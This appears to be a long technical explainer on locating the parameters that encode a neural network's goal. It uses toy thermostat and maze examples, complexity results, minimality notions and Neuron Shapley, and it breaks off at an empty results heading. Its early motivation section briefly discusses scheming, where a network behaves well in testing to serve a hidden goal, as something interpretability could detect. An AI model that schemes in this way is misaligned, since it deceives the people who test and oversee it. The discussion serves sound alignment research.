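# Practical methods for finding the parameters that encode a neural network's goals

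## What it means for parameters to encode a goal

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the function does something useful. Many trained networks behave as though they are pursuing an outcome, such as steering a character to the exit of a maze, pushing boxes onto marked squares, or answering questions in ways that users approve of. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, want to know which parameters make a network pursue one outcome rather than another. Knowing this would let them inspect a network's goal directly and perhaps replace it.

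A neural network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, called weights and biases. The network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds a constant called its bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Once training ends, the parameters stay the same for every input. The number a unit produces for a particular input is its activation, which varies with the input. In a maze-playing network, some activations may track where the exit is in the current maze, while the parameters are the reason the network heads for exits at all.

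Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, starts from random parameters. The network controls an agent in a simulated environment, which gives a numerical reward for certain events, such as reaching the exit. The total reward over one episode is the return. After each batch of episodes, an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly to make the better-rewarded actions more likely, repeating until the return stops rising. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network on a new task or a new reward. In both cases, the reward function remains part of the training program. It affects the network only through these small parameter shifts, and the network's goal is whatever they happen to produce.

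### Why look for a goal in the weights

That goal can differ from the one the designers intended, and testing may not reveal the difference. Suppose every training maze contains a single object, a red triangle, and the agent earns reward for reaching it. An agent that seeks red things and an agent that seeks triangles will earn the same reward. The two behave differently only when color and shape are separated, as in a maze with a red square and a blue triangle, and testers have to think to build that maze. Such tests are easy to think of for a game-playing agent, but there is no obvious limit to the situations worth testing in a general-purpose system.

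The conference slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* warn that "You don't get what you train for" and connect this with the idea of a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself runs some form of optimisation towards an objective it happened to acquire in training. A more troubling case is a network that behaves well in testing because good behaviour serves some other goal, which safety researchers call scheming. Its test results would look the same as those of a network with the intended goal. Adrià Garriga-Alonso of the research organisation FAR.AI, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2025), described his work as using interpretability to detect what a network wants and what it might be scheming towards.

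If researchers could locate a network's goal, they could read it to learn what the network would do in situations that no test covered. They could also change the goal while leaving the network's skills alone, which is called retargeting. In one proposed alignment strategy, which consists almost entirely of retargeting, researchers would find the part of the network that searches for good plans, find where that search gets its target, and write in the target that people want. This strategy assumes that the network contains such a search and that the target can be separated from the rest of the network. Much of the disagreement described below concerns that assumption.

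A goal that never varies need not appear in a network's activations, even though the network computes with them when it acts. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* points out that an agent that doesn't represent its goal in its activations may still have, in its weights, a way of judging actions by that goal. *Trying to isolate objectives* describes several early, deliberately naive attempts to identify the structure that corresponds to a reinforcement-learning model's objective, made more to learn from failures than because they were expected to succeed.

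### The 2022 definition

A reader commenting in 2022 on John Wentworth's post *The Pragmascope Idea* (2022) proposed defining a goal as the minimal set of parameters that one must perturb to make the network optimise a meaningfully different metric without any loss of capability. The post describes an imagined measuring instrument, the "pragmascope", that would take in a trained network and return the concepts it uses. Wentworth compares it to a thermometer, which he argues is useful because a single number per object predicts which of two objects will warm up when they touch. His idea rests on the hypothesis that different systems trained on the same world converge on overlapping sets of concepts. The commenter suggested starting with goals.

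The comment contains no formula, but the idea translates into symbols fairly directly. Let θ stand for the list of all *N* parameters, and let *J*(θ, *M*) measure how well the network does by a metric *M*, relative to the best achievable score. The trained network does well by *M*. Now look for a set *S* of positions in the list, and a new list θ′ that agrees with θ everywhere outside *S*, such that

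*J*(θ′, *M*′) ≥ *J*(θ, *M*)

for some metric *M*′ that differs meaningfully from *M*. The smallest *S* for which this is possible contains the goal-encoding parameters. The condition on capability does most of the work in this definition. Scrambling a network's final layer will certainly stop it from pursuing its old goal, but the scrambled network pursues nothing else competently, so the change does not count.

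The definition builds on an older idea about optimisation in general. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as a physical process in which some part of the world moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations, from a wide range of starting points and despite disturbances along the way. A ball rolling to the bottom of a funnel fits this description, and so does a construction company building a house. The two differ in retargetability, a variable the commenter took from Flint, which is how much of the system must change before it heads for a different target. Swapping the blueprint is enough to make the same workers and machines build a quite different house, but making the ball come to rest somewhere else requires reshaping the whole funnel.

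Networks vary in how retargetable they are. At one end are shallow pattern-matchers and lookup tables, which store a response for each situation. These responses all presuppose the old goal, so changing the goal means rewriting most of them. At the other end is an idealised mesa-optimizer with one explicit objective in one place, as easy to swap as the blueprint. Between these, the commenter put systems made of many heuristics that draw on a shared model of the world. Such a system may be retargetable only in certain directions, or only if someone rewrites all the heuristics together so that they fit one another. The commenter also concluded that the fraction of parameters one must change to retarget a network, |*S*|/*N*, roughly measures how much of an optimiser it is.

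The comment left open how to find the set with a practical amount of computation, but it suggested first trying Neuron Shapley, a method for scoring neurons. Another reader replied that a change can be small in ways other than altering few neurons.

### A thermostat with six parameters

The definition is easier to judge on a network small enough to check by hand. Take a thermostat that reads the room temperature *T* and must choose between turning on the radiator and turning on the air conditioning, with a target temperature *T*\*. It has one input, two hidden units and two outputs:

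*h*₁ = ReLU(*T*\* − *T*)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*T* − *T*\*)

The first hidden unit has weight −1 and bias *T*\*, and the second has weight 1 and bias −*T*\*. Each passes its value to its own output with a weight of 1. The radiator comes on if the first output is at least as large as the second, and otherwise the air conditioning does. With a target of 20 degrees, a room at 18 degrees gives hidden values of 2 and 0, so the radiator comes on. A room at 23 degrees gives 0 and 3, so the air conditioning comes on.

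The goal is easy to locate in this network because the two biases, 20 and −20, encode the target temperature. Changing them to 22 and −22 makes the thermostat do the same job for a target of 22. So far the network looks like the ideal case in the 2022 proposal.

Two complications arise even in a network this small. First, the stored numbers are partly arbitrary. For any positive factor α, ReLU(α*z*) equals α·ReLU(*z*), so multiplying a hidden unit's weight and bias by α and its output weight by 1/α doesn't change what the thermostat does. With α = 3, the biases become 60 and −60, and no parameter in the network equals 20 any more. The two units can also have different factors. Every such rescaling preserves the ratio of a hidden unit's bias to its weight. That ratio with its sign reversed is always 20, so finding the target requires the weights as well as the biases.

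The word "minimal" creates a second complication, because the target appears in both biases but changing one of them is enough to move it. If the first bias goes from 20 to 24 and the second stays at −20, the two hidden units balance at 22 degrees, which becomes the thermostat's new target.

| Version of the thermostat | Hidden biases | Hidden units at 18° | At 21° | At 23° | Cools above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
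| Original | 20, −20 | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 3 | 20° |
| Rescaled by α = 3 | 60, −60 | 6, 0 | 0, 3 | 0, 9 | 20° |
| Both biases changed | 22, −22 | 4, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 22° |
| First bias changed | 24, −20 | 6, 0 | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 22° |

Changing a single parameter other than the first bias can also move the target to 22. Setting the second bias to −22 works because both units then give zero between 20 and 22 degrees, and the tie goes to the radiator. Changing the first unit's input weight from −1 to about −0.82 also works. A literal search for the smallest set would therefore find several equally good single parameters, with no rule for choosing among them, whereas a person who understood the design would name two parameters.

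The candidates are not equivalent either. Changing the first bias alone can raise the target but cannot lower it. If that bias is set to 18, both units give zero at 19 degrees, so the radiator still comes on and the thermostat keeps regulating to 20. Parameters that redirect a network to one new goal may therefore fail with another, which is a reason to test any located goal on targets that were not used to find it.

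The proposed measure of how much of an optimiser a system is works less well on this example. A lookup table that stores one action for each whole degree from 0 to 40 has 41 entries, and raising its target from 20 to 22 means rewriting two of them, or about 5%. The same change to the network means rewriting one parameter out of six, or about 17%, so the measure ranks the lookup table as the better optimiser, the reverse of what the commenter intended. Raising the target to 35 instead restores the expected order, because the table then needs fifteen new entries and the network still needs only one. The ranking therefore depends on how different a "meaningfully different" metric has to be. The fraction also depends on the size of the rest of the system. If the same thermostat were attached to a camera-based temperature sensor with a million parameters, |*S*|/*N* would fall to about one in a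 million, though the goal would be the same.

A variant of the thermostat shows a limit of searching for goals in parameters. This version has a second input, a dial on which the user sets the target temperature. The target is now an activation, because the network receives it as an input each time it runs. The parameters encode the more general disposition to bring the room to whatever temperature the dial shows.

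### A maze planner with no number for its target

In the thermostat a person can at least point at the target. The next design removes even that. An agent sees a picture of a maze containing a mouse, which it controls, a yellow star and a red gem, and it has to get the mouse to the star. It works in three steps. A model of the world predicts where each possible sequence of moves would leave the mouse. An evaluation function gives each predicted outcome a score, and the agent then carries out the sequence with the highest score. The evaluation function takes six inputs, the horizontal and vertical positions of mouse, star and gem, and computes

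*V* = −(|*m*ₓ − *s*ₓ| + |*m*ᵧ − *s*ᵧ|)

where *m* is the position of the mouse and *s* that of the star. The score reaches its maximum, zero, when the mouse is on the star. (It ignores walls, so it is only a stand-in for the true walking distance.)

A small network can compute this. Since |*z*| equals ReLU(*z*) + ReLU(−*z*), four hidden units are enough, two for the horizontal distance and two for the vertical, each with a weight of 1 on one position and −1 on another. The target is encoded in which inputs the weights connect, their signs, and how the rest of the agent uses the result. Each weight is just 1, −1 or 0, and none represents the star on its own.

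Retargeting is still possible. Moving the four weights that read the star's position to the gem's position changes eight numbers and sends the mouse to the gem. The world model and the step that picks the best plan stay the same. Swapping the star's and the gem's coordinates as they enter the evaluation function has the same effect. It is also possible to read the goal by searching for the inputs that give the highest score and noting that the mouse is on the star in all of them. But these methods assume that somebody has already found and recognised the evaluation function inside a much larger network, which is probably the hardest step. Both of these networks are designs on paper, and their layout is clean because a person chose it. Training may or may not produce anything similar.

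### Do trained networks have a separable goal?

The 2022 definition can be applied to any network, but it is informative only if the smallest set is small. It would be small in the kind of system that Joe Carlsmith calls clean in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, part of a longer report on scheming. Carlsmith writes that much discussion of AI alignment divides a system's cognition into a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine", which includes its model of the world, its means-end reasoning and its other skills. In a clean system, if the content of the slot changes, the engine smoothly serves the new goal. A messy system is a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that particular situations set off, and its final goals, intermediate goals, beliefs and abilities are hard to separate.

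Flexibility is the reason to expect a network to encode its goals somewhat separately from its reasoning. People can often do a passable job on their first attempt at an unfamiliar task, so they must have something like a reasoning engine that can serve many ends. Developers want AI systems with the same breadth, and explicit reasoning about means and ends can handle new obstacles where fixed habits fail.

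Efficiency, on the other hand, favours rules of thumb over explicit reasoning about a goal. In Carlsmith's example, a bond trader with the right rules of thumb will often outperform a colleague who reasons through every trade, even though the same rules would fail in another market. Training favours such rules because it rewards performance on the training tasks within a fixed budget of computation. Limited computation also restricts search. A network that can spend 10¹⁵ operations on a decision cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, so its performance depends mostly on proposing good candidates. If training shaped the proposals around the old goal, replacing the criterion that chooses among them achieves little, because the network never proposes the plans that would serve the new goal.

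Messiness would also undermine the condition that capability stay intact. Carlsmith imagines two equally intelligent and fit applicants for a job on a factory farm. Fred enjoys the work for its own sake, while Bob cares deeply about animals and wants to donate his wages to animal charities. Bob has every reason to do the job well, but he will probably do it worse than Fred because his compassion affects what he notices and how he handles the animals, as well as what he wants. In a network of this kind, no small set of parameters could change the goal without also affecting performance. Carlsmith is asking whether training could turn one kind of model into another by a tiny adjustment, and he thinks a messy system would need a more thorough reworking of its heuristics, tastes and patterns of attention. A researcher editing the parameters would face the same obstacle. Carlsmith admits that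 the distinction is not fully clear to him, treats it as a spectrum, and places humans somewhere in the middle.

The limited evidence from small trained networks gives some support to the messy picture. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that pursued several goals depending on context but could still be partly controlled.

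Another objection is that part of the goal may lie outside the network. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask the reader to imagine a mouse that has learned to look for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. In its usual surroundings the mouse reliably gets cheese, and an observer would call cheese its goal. Its internals contain only "yellow", which leads it to cheese as long as cheese is the yellow thing around. Somebody who decoded those internals perfectly would still need to know the environment to say what the mouse was after. The search may also find a subgoal instead of the final goal. An agent that fetches a banana as one step in a longer plan will represent the banana somewhere, but editing that representation may only make the agent carry out the plan another way.

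Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that goal-directedness is not an objective property. On their view, measuring it shows how well a chosen formal model fits a system. They point out that a tennis player who wants to win a match and one who wants to win it by a certain margin may behave identically, and that there is no general method for saying which goal a system has. The environment can also hide the difference between having a goal and having none. If the cheese in the maze is replaced with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, random wandering becomes indistinguishable from the pursuit of black holes. Whether that mouse counts as goal-directed then depends on how the modeller defines its options and its utility. They also draw on biology, citing El-Gaby and colleagues' finding that the brains of mice track progress through the structure of a task. An animal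 with that kind of code can reach a goal without explicitly representing it.

Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks built from artificial data. They then trained probes, which are small models, to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither linear nor non-linear probes did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded in weights, because many different settings of the weights realise the same goal.

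The result does not fully support the conclusion. The thermostat has a definite target even though its weights can take infinitely many values, so a probe that compares raw weights across networks has to detect the goal despite this variation. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the probes may be at fault. Sorting points into two classes is also a weak example of having a goal. Most importantly, the 2022 definition concerns which parameters of a single network would redirect it if changed, and does not require two networks to store a goal in the same way.

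Their broader point does apply to the definition, which doesn't specify what metric a network is optimising to begin with, or what makes another metric meaningfully different. A researcher can choose both metrics for a given experiment, such as reward for reaching the star and reward for reaching the gem, and then test whether a small change to the parameters takes the network from competence at one to equal competence at the other. The result will hold for that pair of rewards and the mazes used in the test, but may differ for another pair. Rajcic and Søgaard leave room for this kind of test, since they accept that measures of goal-directedness can be practical tools if the modelling assumptions are explicit.

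## The ideal search and its cost

With unlimited computing power, a researcher could find a network's goal-encoding parameters without understanding how the network works. A program would go through every possible subset of the parameters, look for new values that redirect the network toward a different goal, and keep the smallest subset for which it found them. Nobody can run this search on a network of useful size, but every practical method approximates it.

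### The search as an optimisation problem

The version here fills in details that the 2022 comment did not supply. Suppose that training on a reward *R* produced a network with parameters θ, and let *R*′ be a new reward. Write *J*(θ, *R*′) for the average return that the network earns under *R*′. Now train a second network of the same design on *R*′ alone, and call this specialist's parameters θ\*. The search is then to

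minimise |*S*| over all sets *S* of parameters and all new values θ′,

subject to θ′ᵢ = θᵢ for every *i* outside *S*,

and *J*(θ′, *R*′) ≥ *J*(θ\*, *R*′) − ε.

The specialist's score stands in for the best achievable score, which is usually unknown. The tolerance ε is needed because two training runs on the same reward rarely end with exactly the same return. Minimising |*S*| amounts to minimising the number of nonzero entries in θ′ − θ. A method described later replaces that count with a penalty on the size of the changes, which gives a problem that ordinary fine-tuning can handle.

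The informal definition requires the new metric to be "meaningfully different". If *R*′ is double *R*, or if the two rewards agree in every maze used for testing, the original network already satisfies the condition and the smallest set is empty. The original network should therefore score well below the specialist on *R*′.

A new goal can also be too easy. Suppose a maze-playing network has an output for standing still, and *R*′ rewards the agent for not moving. Raising the bias on that output far enough makes the agent stand still in every maze, and no specialist could do better. The search would return this single bias, which is unrelated to how the network encoded its old goal. To avoid such results, earning the new reward should take about as much skill as earning the old one.

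Capability is hard to compare across goals because rewards can differ in both scale and difficulty. An agent might earn 10 points for a star and 1 point for a gem, and gems might be harder to reach because they lie in dead ends. Comparing the edited network with a specialist trained on the same reward addresses both problems, though a specialist whose training stopped early is easier to match. The comparison also tests only the skills the new reward requires. If gems never lie behind locked doors, a network that has lost the ability to use keys can still match the gem specialist.

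It is also debatable whether sets of parameters are the right thing to count. One advantage is that the count doesn't depend on the arbitrary scale of the parameter values, because any set that works in the original thermostat also works in the rescaled one. A measure based on how far the values move would differ between the two.

On the other hand, some simple changes affect many parameters. The reader who replied to the 2022 comment gave the example of low-rank updates, which change a whole weight matrix along only a few directions. In a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, 2,000 numbers are enough to specify an update along one direction, but that update can alter all million entries, and the search would then count it as a change to a million parameters. If networks store goals along directions of this kind, the smallest set of parameters will be large even though the goal is easy to change, and a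 search over directions would be more informative.

### Counting the sets

Consider a network with 5 million parameters, which is tiny beside a modern language model, and suppose that its goal occupies 2,500 of them, or 0.05%. The number of ways to choose 2,500 parameters from 5 million is

5,000,000! / (2,500! × 4,997,500!) ≈ 10⁹³³⁶.

The researcher wouldn't know in advance that the answer is 2,500, so the search would have to start with single parameters and work up to larger sets. If a computer could test each set in one second, the single parameters would take 58 days. The pairs, of which there are about 1.25 × 10¹³, would take nearly 400,000 years.

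One second is also far too optimistic. Testing a set requires a full training run to find the best new values for its parameters, and then enough episodes to estimate the return. A successful run proves that the set works, but a failed run may just mean that training did not find the right values.

### Running the search on the thermostat

The thermostat has only six parameters, which form 63 non-empty sets, so the search can run to completion. The old reward is given for running the radiator at temperatures up to 20 degrees and the air conditioning above that. The new reward moves the boundary to 22 degrees. A perfect specialist is easy to write down, so the tolerance can be zero, which means an edited thermostat has to choose correctly at every temperature.

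The search begins with single parameters. The table lists the value each would need and includes a target of 18 degrees for later comparison.

| Parameter changed on its own | Original value | Value for a target of 22° | Value for a target of 18° |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit, weight | −1 | −0.82 | none works |
| First hidden unit, bias | 20 | 24 | none works |
| Second hidden unit, weight | 1 | 0.91 | 1.22 |
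| Second hidden unit, bias | −20 | −22 | −16 |
| Either output weight | 1 | none works | none works |

Changing any one of the four hidden-unit parameters can move the target to 22, but changing only the output weights cannot. At both 21 and 23 degrees the first hidden unit gives zero and the second gives a positive number, so no choice of output weights turns on the radiator at 21 and the air conditioning at 23. Any set that includes a hidden-unit parameter works, because the other parameters can keep their old values, and 60 of the 63 sets include one.

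The search therefore stops at size one, with four answers tied, none of which includes both of the biases that hold the target.

The candidates differ in the column for 18 degrees. Changing the first hidden unit's weight cannot lower the target, for the same reason that changing its bias cannot. Changing the second bias can set any target. Changing the second weight can set any target above zero degrees, but at zero the weight is multiplied by a temperature of zero and has no effect.

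The second bias can reach every target only because of how ties are broken, so this result doesn't show that the goal is located there. If ties went to the air conditioning instead, the first bias could reach every target and the second could only lower the target. The single-parameter edit is also fragile. With the second bias at −22, the choice between 20 and 22 degrees depends on a tie, so a little noise would make it random. Changing both biases fixes this, but that edit ranks worse under the definition because it is larger.

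### Hardness results for related problems

A cleverer algorithm might find the smallest set without trying every set. Computer scientists have studied how much such algorithms can help with several similar problems.

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied questions about a network's inputs. In their example, a journal uses a network to accept or reject papers. A researcher whose paper is rejected might ask for the minimum change required, which is the smallest number of features to change so that the network accepts it. They might also ask for a minimum sufficient reason, which is the smallest set of features that guarantees rejection whatever the rest of the paper is like. For ReLU networks with binary inputs, Barceló, Monet and colleagues proved that the first problem is NP-complete and the second is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

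Solutions to an NP-complete problem are quick to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that always finds them in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. With a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem, even checking a proposed solution appears to be hard. To confirm that ten features guarantee rejection, for example, one has to rule out that any combination of values for the other features would prevent it. Hidden layers make these questions difficult. Barceló and colleagues showed that both problems are easy for a network without hidden layers, because one can rank the features by their weights and take the most important ones.

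The goal search selects parts of the network instead of parts of the input, which brings it closer to circuit discovery. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that accounts for some behaviour. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analysed many versions of the problem for standard layered networks. In one version, the task is to find a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the network's output when every other neuron is removed. This is NP-complete if the circuit only has to match the network on one known input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it has to match on all inputs. The problem remains hard even for shallow networks, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee to find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

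Network repair means adjusting a trained network's weights so that it meets a specification it currently violates, such as never giving a certain output for a certain range of inputs. According to *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022), verifying such a property for a ReLU network is NP-complete, and the complexity rises to Σ₂-complete when the problem is to decide whether there are any weights for which the property holds on all inputs. The goal search has a similar form, with good play across all mazes in place of the property.

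*Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2020) describes the repair method closest to the goal search. It aims to fix a network by tuning a minimal set of neurons. A verifier looks for an input on which the network violates a required property, and the algorithm tunes relevant neurons until the network satisfies the property on that input. The algorithm may modify only a limited number of neurons. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) puts the limit for verification-based repair at a few hundred neurons.

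None of these proofs covers the goal search as stated above. The search's condition is an average return over many episodes, which a researcher can estimate by sampling, without checking every possible input. But unlike circuit discovery, the search must find new numerical values as well as choose a set of parameters, which makes it harder in that respect. Hardness results also describe only the worst case. They rule out an algorithm that is fast on every network, but trained networks might have structure that makes their goals easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for circuits, though they think the experimental evidence so far points against it.

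There may also be more than one smallest set of parameters that is enough to change a network's goal. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) asks which inputs a system can do without while still making all the same decisions. If every combination of input values can occur, there is exactly one smallest set of inputs to keep, because the overlap of any two adequate sets is also adequate. With parameters, the overlap may not be adequate. Each of the thermostat's biases is enough on its own to move the target to 22, but two sets that each contain a different bias have no parameters in common, so their overlap leaves nothing to change.

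In another of Simas's results, a classifier of handwritten digits received each image as 16 blocks. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve every prediction on 510 held-out images, but preserving the predictions on all possible combinations of blocks took 15. Similarly, a set of goal-encoding parameters that looks complete on a sample of mazes may be too small for others.

### Four kinds of minimal

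Adolfi and colleagues did find a version of circuit discovery that an efficient algorithm can solve. The algorithm returns a working circuit and identifies one neuron whose removal breaks it. They call such a circuit quasi-minimal, and the rest of it may contain any number of superfluous neurons. They suggest that some popular methods, which delete one component at a time and test whether behaviour changes, produce interesting results because they are good at finding quasi-minimal circuits.

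Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four kinds of minimality and illustrate them with a toy network. The network has six components and two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, that are each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 when an odd number of the components are 1. Component *v*₁ copies *x*₂, *v*₂ and *v*₃ both copy *x*₁, *v*₄ and *v*₅ both give 1 when the inputs differ, and *v*₆ always gives 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs *x*₂.

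| Kind of circuit | Requirement | Example | Tests needed for *n* components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks it | *v*₁ to *v*₅ | about log *n* |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ | up to about *n*² |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | *v*₂, *v*₄ | *n*, if enlarging a working circuit never breaks it |
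| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | *v*₁ | no efficient general method |

The locally minimal circuit shows that removing one component at a time can be misleading. Removing either *v*₂ or *v*₃ alone makes the output wrong, but removing both leaves *v*₁, which gives the correct output by itself. The 2022 definition requires the goal-encoding equivalent of a cardinally minimal circuit, the most demanding of the four.

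The condition in the third row of the table is that enlarging a working circuit never breaks it, which Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity. The toy network doesn't meet this condition, because *v*₁ works alone but *v*₁ and *v*₂ together do not. The goal search always meets it. If changing a set of parameters is enough to redirect the network, then so is changing any larger set that contains it, because the extra parameters can keep their original values.

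This makes a simple greedy method much more useful for goals than for circuits in general. The method starts with every parameter free to change. It then freezes each parameter in turn at its original value and tests whether the network can still be redirected. If it can, the parameter stays frozen; otherwise it is freed again. After one pass, the free parameters form a subset-minimal set, meaning that none of them can be frozen without losing the ability to redirect the network. A different set may be smaller, and the result depends on the order in which parameters are tested. If the pass over the thermostat runs from the first hidden unit to the second and then to the output weights, taking each unit's weight before its bias, only the second bias is left free. In the reverse order, only the first weight is left free.

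For the 5-million-parameter network, the greedy method needs 5 million tests instead of 10⁹³³⁶. At an hour per test, they would still take about 570 years. A binary search needs only about 23 tests, or about a day, but it must first put the parameters in a fixed order and can only choose where to cut the list. It can find a small set only if the ordering is good, and otherwise might return nearly the whole network. Both estimates assume that every test is exact. In practice, each test is a training run, which may fail on a large set after succeeding on a smaller one.

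Hadad and colleagues also describe a way to approach the cardinally minimal circuit without listing every candidate. When monotonicity holds, they look for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal breaks the full network. Every working circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set, so the size of the smallest collection that includes a component from every blocking set found so far is a lower bound on the size of any working circuit. For goals, the equivalent of a blocking set is a group of parameters that prevents retargeting when all of them are frozen. In the thermostat, the weights and biases of the two hidden units form such a group for a target of 22, so at least one of these parameters has to change.

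They also used a verifier to prove that a circuit's output stays close to the full network's for every input within small regions around chosen images. Their network for recognising handwritten digits had 31 neurons and 10,479 parameters. The ordinary method, which tests a circuit only on sampled images, took about 0.3 seconds and found circuits averaging 12.6 neurons, but only 19% of these stayed close to the full network throughout the surrounding regions. The verified method took about ten minutes per circuit and found circuits averaging 15.8 neurons, all of which stayed close throughout.

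Each of those circuits covered the neighbourhoods of just three images. The largest network in the study had 72 components to search, and finding a verified circuit in it took about 50 minutes. In their closest approximation of the cardinally minimal circuit, Hadad and colleagues limited each blocking set to three components. They acknowledge that verification, though improving, is still limited for state-of-the-art models. A search over 5 million individual parameters is well beyond what these methods have handled.

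### Checks for a cheaper method

No practical method will prove that the set of parameters it returns is the smallest, so the researcher needs other evidence that the set encodes the goal. The researcher can draw four checks from the formal statement and the thermostat.

The edit has to change the agent's goal. Testing this requires mazes that separate the star from the gem, because when they share a corner, an agent heading for either one will reach both. The test also needs to measure returns under both rewards before and after the edit. A fall in the old return alone is weak evidence, since damage to the network would also cause it.

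The edit has to preserve capability, so the edited network should perform nearly as well as the specialist in situations that weren't used to choose the new values. Even a very small edit can fail this check. In an example from *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021), changing one weight from 0.01 to 0.02 corrects a misclassified input but causes the network to misclassify another input it had previously classified correctly.

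Other parameter sets of the same size must fail to produce the new goal. If a researcher trains only 2,500 parameters on the new reward, those parameters may learn the new task from scratch, wherever they are in the network. To check whether the chosen set is special, the researcher can train other sets of 2,500, preferably from the same layers and by the same amount. The thermostat's first bias does poorly on this test, because three of the five other single parameters can also move the target to 22.

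The same set must also pass a novel-goal test. The researcher can give its parameters new values for each goal but cannot choose a new set. The first bias also fails this test because it cannot lower the target. The test is especially important when the method used the new reward to find the set, because the set may then contain parameters that suit that one reward but have little to do with how the network represents goals.

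A set that passes all four could still be much larger than necessary, or be one of several that work equally well. The strongest check is therefore to run the method on a network where the goal's location is already known. The thermostat qualifies because its designer wrote the target into both biases, so a method that returned only one would have missed the other. But such a network has to be specially built or trained, and a method that finds a goal put in a known place may not find one that ordinary training has spread across the network.

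## Scoring individual neurons by their contribution

The 2022 commenter suggested starting with Neuron Shapley, which scores each neuron by how much it contributes to a network's performance. Researchers had already used it to find a few neurons responsible for biased predictions, and the commenter wondered whether it could also find those responsible for a goal.

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) developed the method for image classifiers. It requires only a trained network and a numerical measure of its performance, such as accuracy on a set of images or, for an agent, return. It scores filters, which play the role of neurons in networks that process images. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network slides across an image to detect one pattern. To remove a filter, Ghorbani and Zou fix its output at its average over a set of images, without changing any other weights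 or retraining the network.

### The Shapley value

The simplest way to score a neuron is to remove it alone and measure the drop in performance. This can mislead when neurons interact, so Neuron Shapley averages a neuron's effect over every possible combination of other neurons. Let *N* be the set of all *n* neurons, and let *V*(*S*) be the network's performance when only the neurons in *S* are present. The score of neuron *i* is

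*φ*ᵢ = (1/*n*) Σ [*V*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *V*(*S*)] / C(*n* − 1, |*S*|),

where the sum runs over every set *S* that excludes *i*, and C(*n* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of such sets with the same size as *S*. The formula averages the neuron's effect over all sets of a given size, and then over the sizes.

Lloyd Shapley proposed this formula in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among the players of a cooperative game. It is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, given here as applied to neurons. A neuron that never changes performance, whatever other neurons are present, scores zero. Two neurons that make the same difference to every set of other neurons get equal scores. If a performance measure is the sum of two others, a neuron's score on it is the sum of its scores on those two, a property called additivity. The scores of all the neurons add up to the whole network's performance minus its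 performance with every neuron removed.

A network with two neurons and a best possible return of 10 shows why single removals mislead.

| How the neurons interact | Return with both | With one | With neither | Drop when one is removed | Shapley score of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Both are necessary | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Each cancels the other's harm | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

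When either neuron is enough, removing just one has no effect, so single removals make both look unimportant even though the network fails when both are removed. Each neuron's Shapley score is 5, the average of the 10 it adds if it arrives first and the 0 it adds if it arrives second. In the last row, a case that Ghorbani and Zou describe, single removals make both neurons look essential even though removing the pair doesn't hurt performance.

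The scores still lose information, since the top two rows differ but both give 5 and 5. The difference would matter to someone trying to change a goal. If either neuron alone can produce the old behaviour, editing one leaves the old mechanism intact in the other.

### Estimating the scores

The formula covers every subset of neurons, and a network with 17,216 filters has 2¹⁷²¹⁶ subsets. Ghorbani and Zou therefore estimate the scores by sampling, with two shortcuts.

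The algorithm puts the neurons in a random order and removes them one at a time, measuring performance after each removal. The drop in performance after removing a neuron is one sample of its contribution. The average of these samples over many random orders converges on the neuron's Shapley score.

Most of each removal order doesn't need to be evaluated, because a network stops working long before its last neuron is removed. Removing about 10% of the filters at random breaks Inception-v3, a widely used image classifier, and about 20% breaks the smaller SqueezeNet. Once performance falls below a chosen threshold, the algorithm records zero for the remaining neurons and starts a new order. This truncation reduces computation roughly tenfold, but it also makes the scores mostly reflect what a neuron does in a nearly intact network.

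The other shortcut applies when the researcher only wants to know which *k* neurons score highest. It comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler decides which slot machine to try next. The algorithm tracks a running average and a confidence interval for each neuron. It keeps sampling a neuron only while the *k*-th largest average lies inside that neuron's interval, and stops when no such neuron remains. On SqueezeNet, with *k* set to 100, plain sampling took on the order of 100,000 samples per filter, and the bandit version under 10,000 for most filters. The two sets of scores ranked the filters almost identically, with a correlation of 0.988.

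### Results on image classifiers

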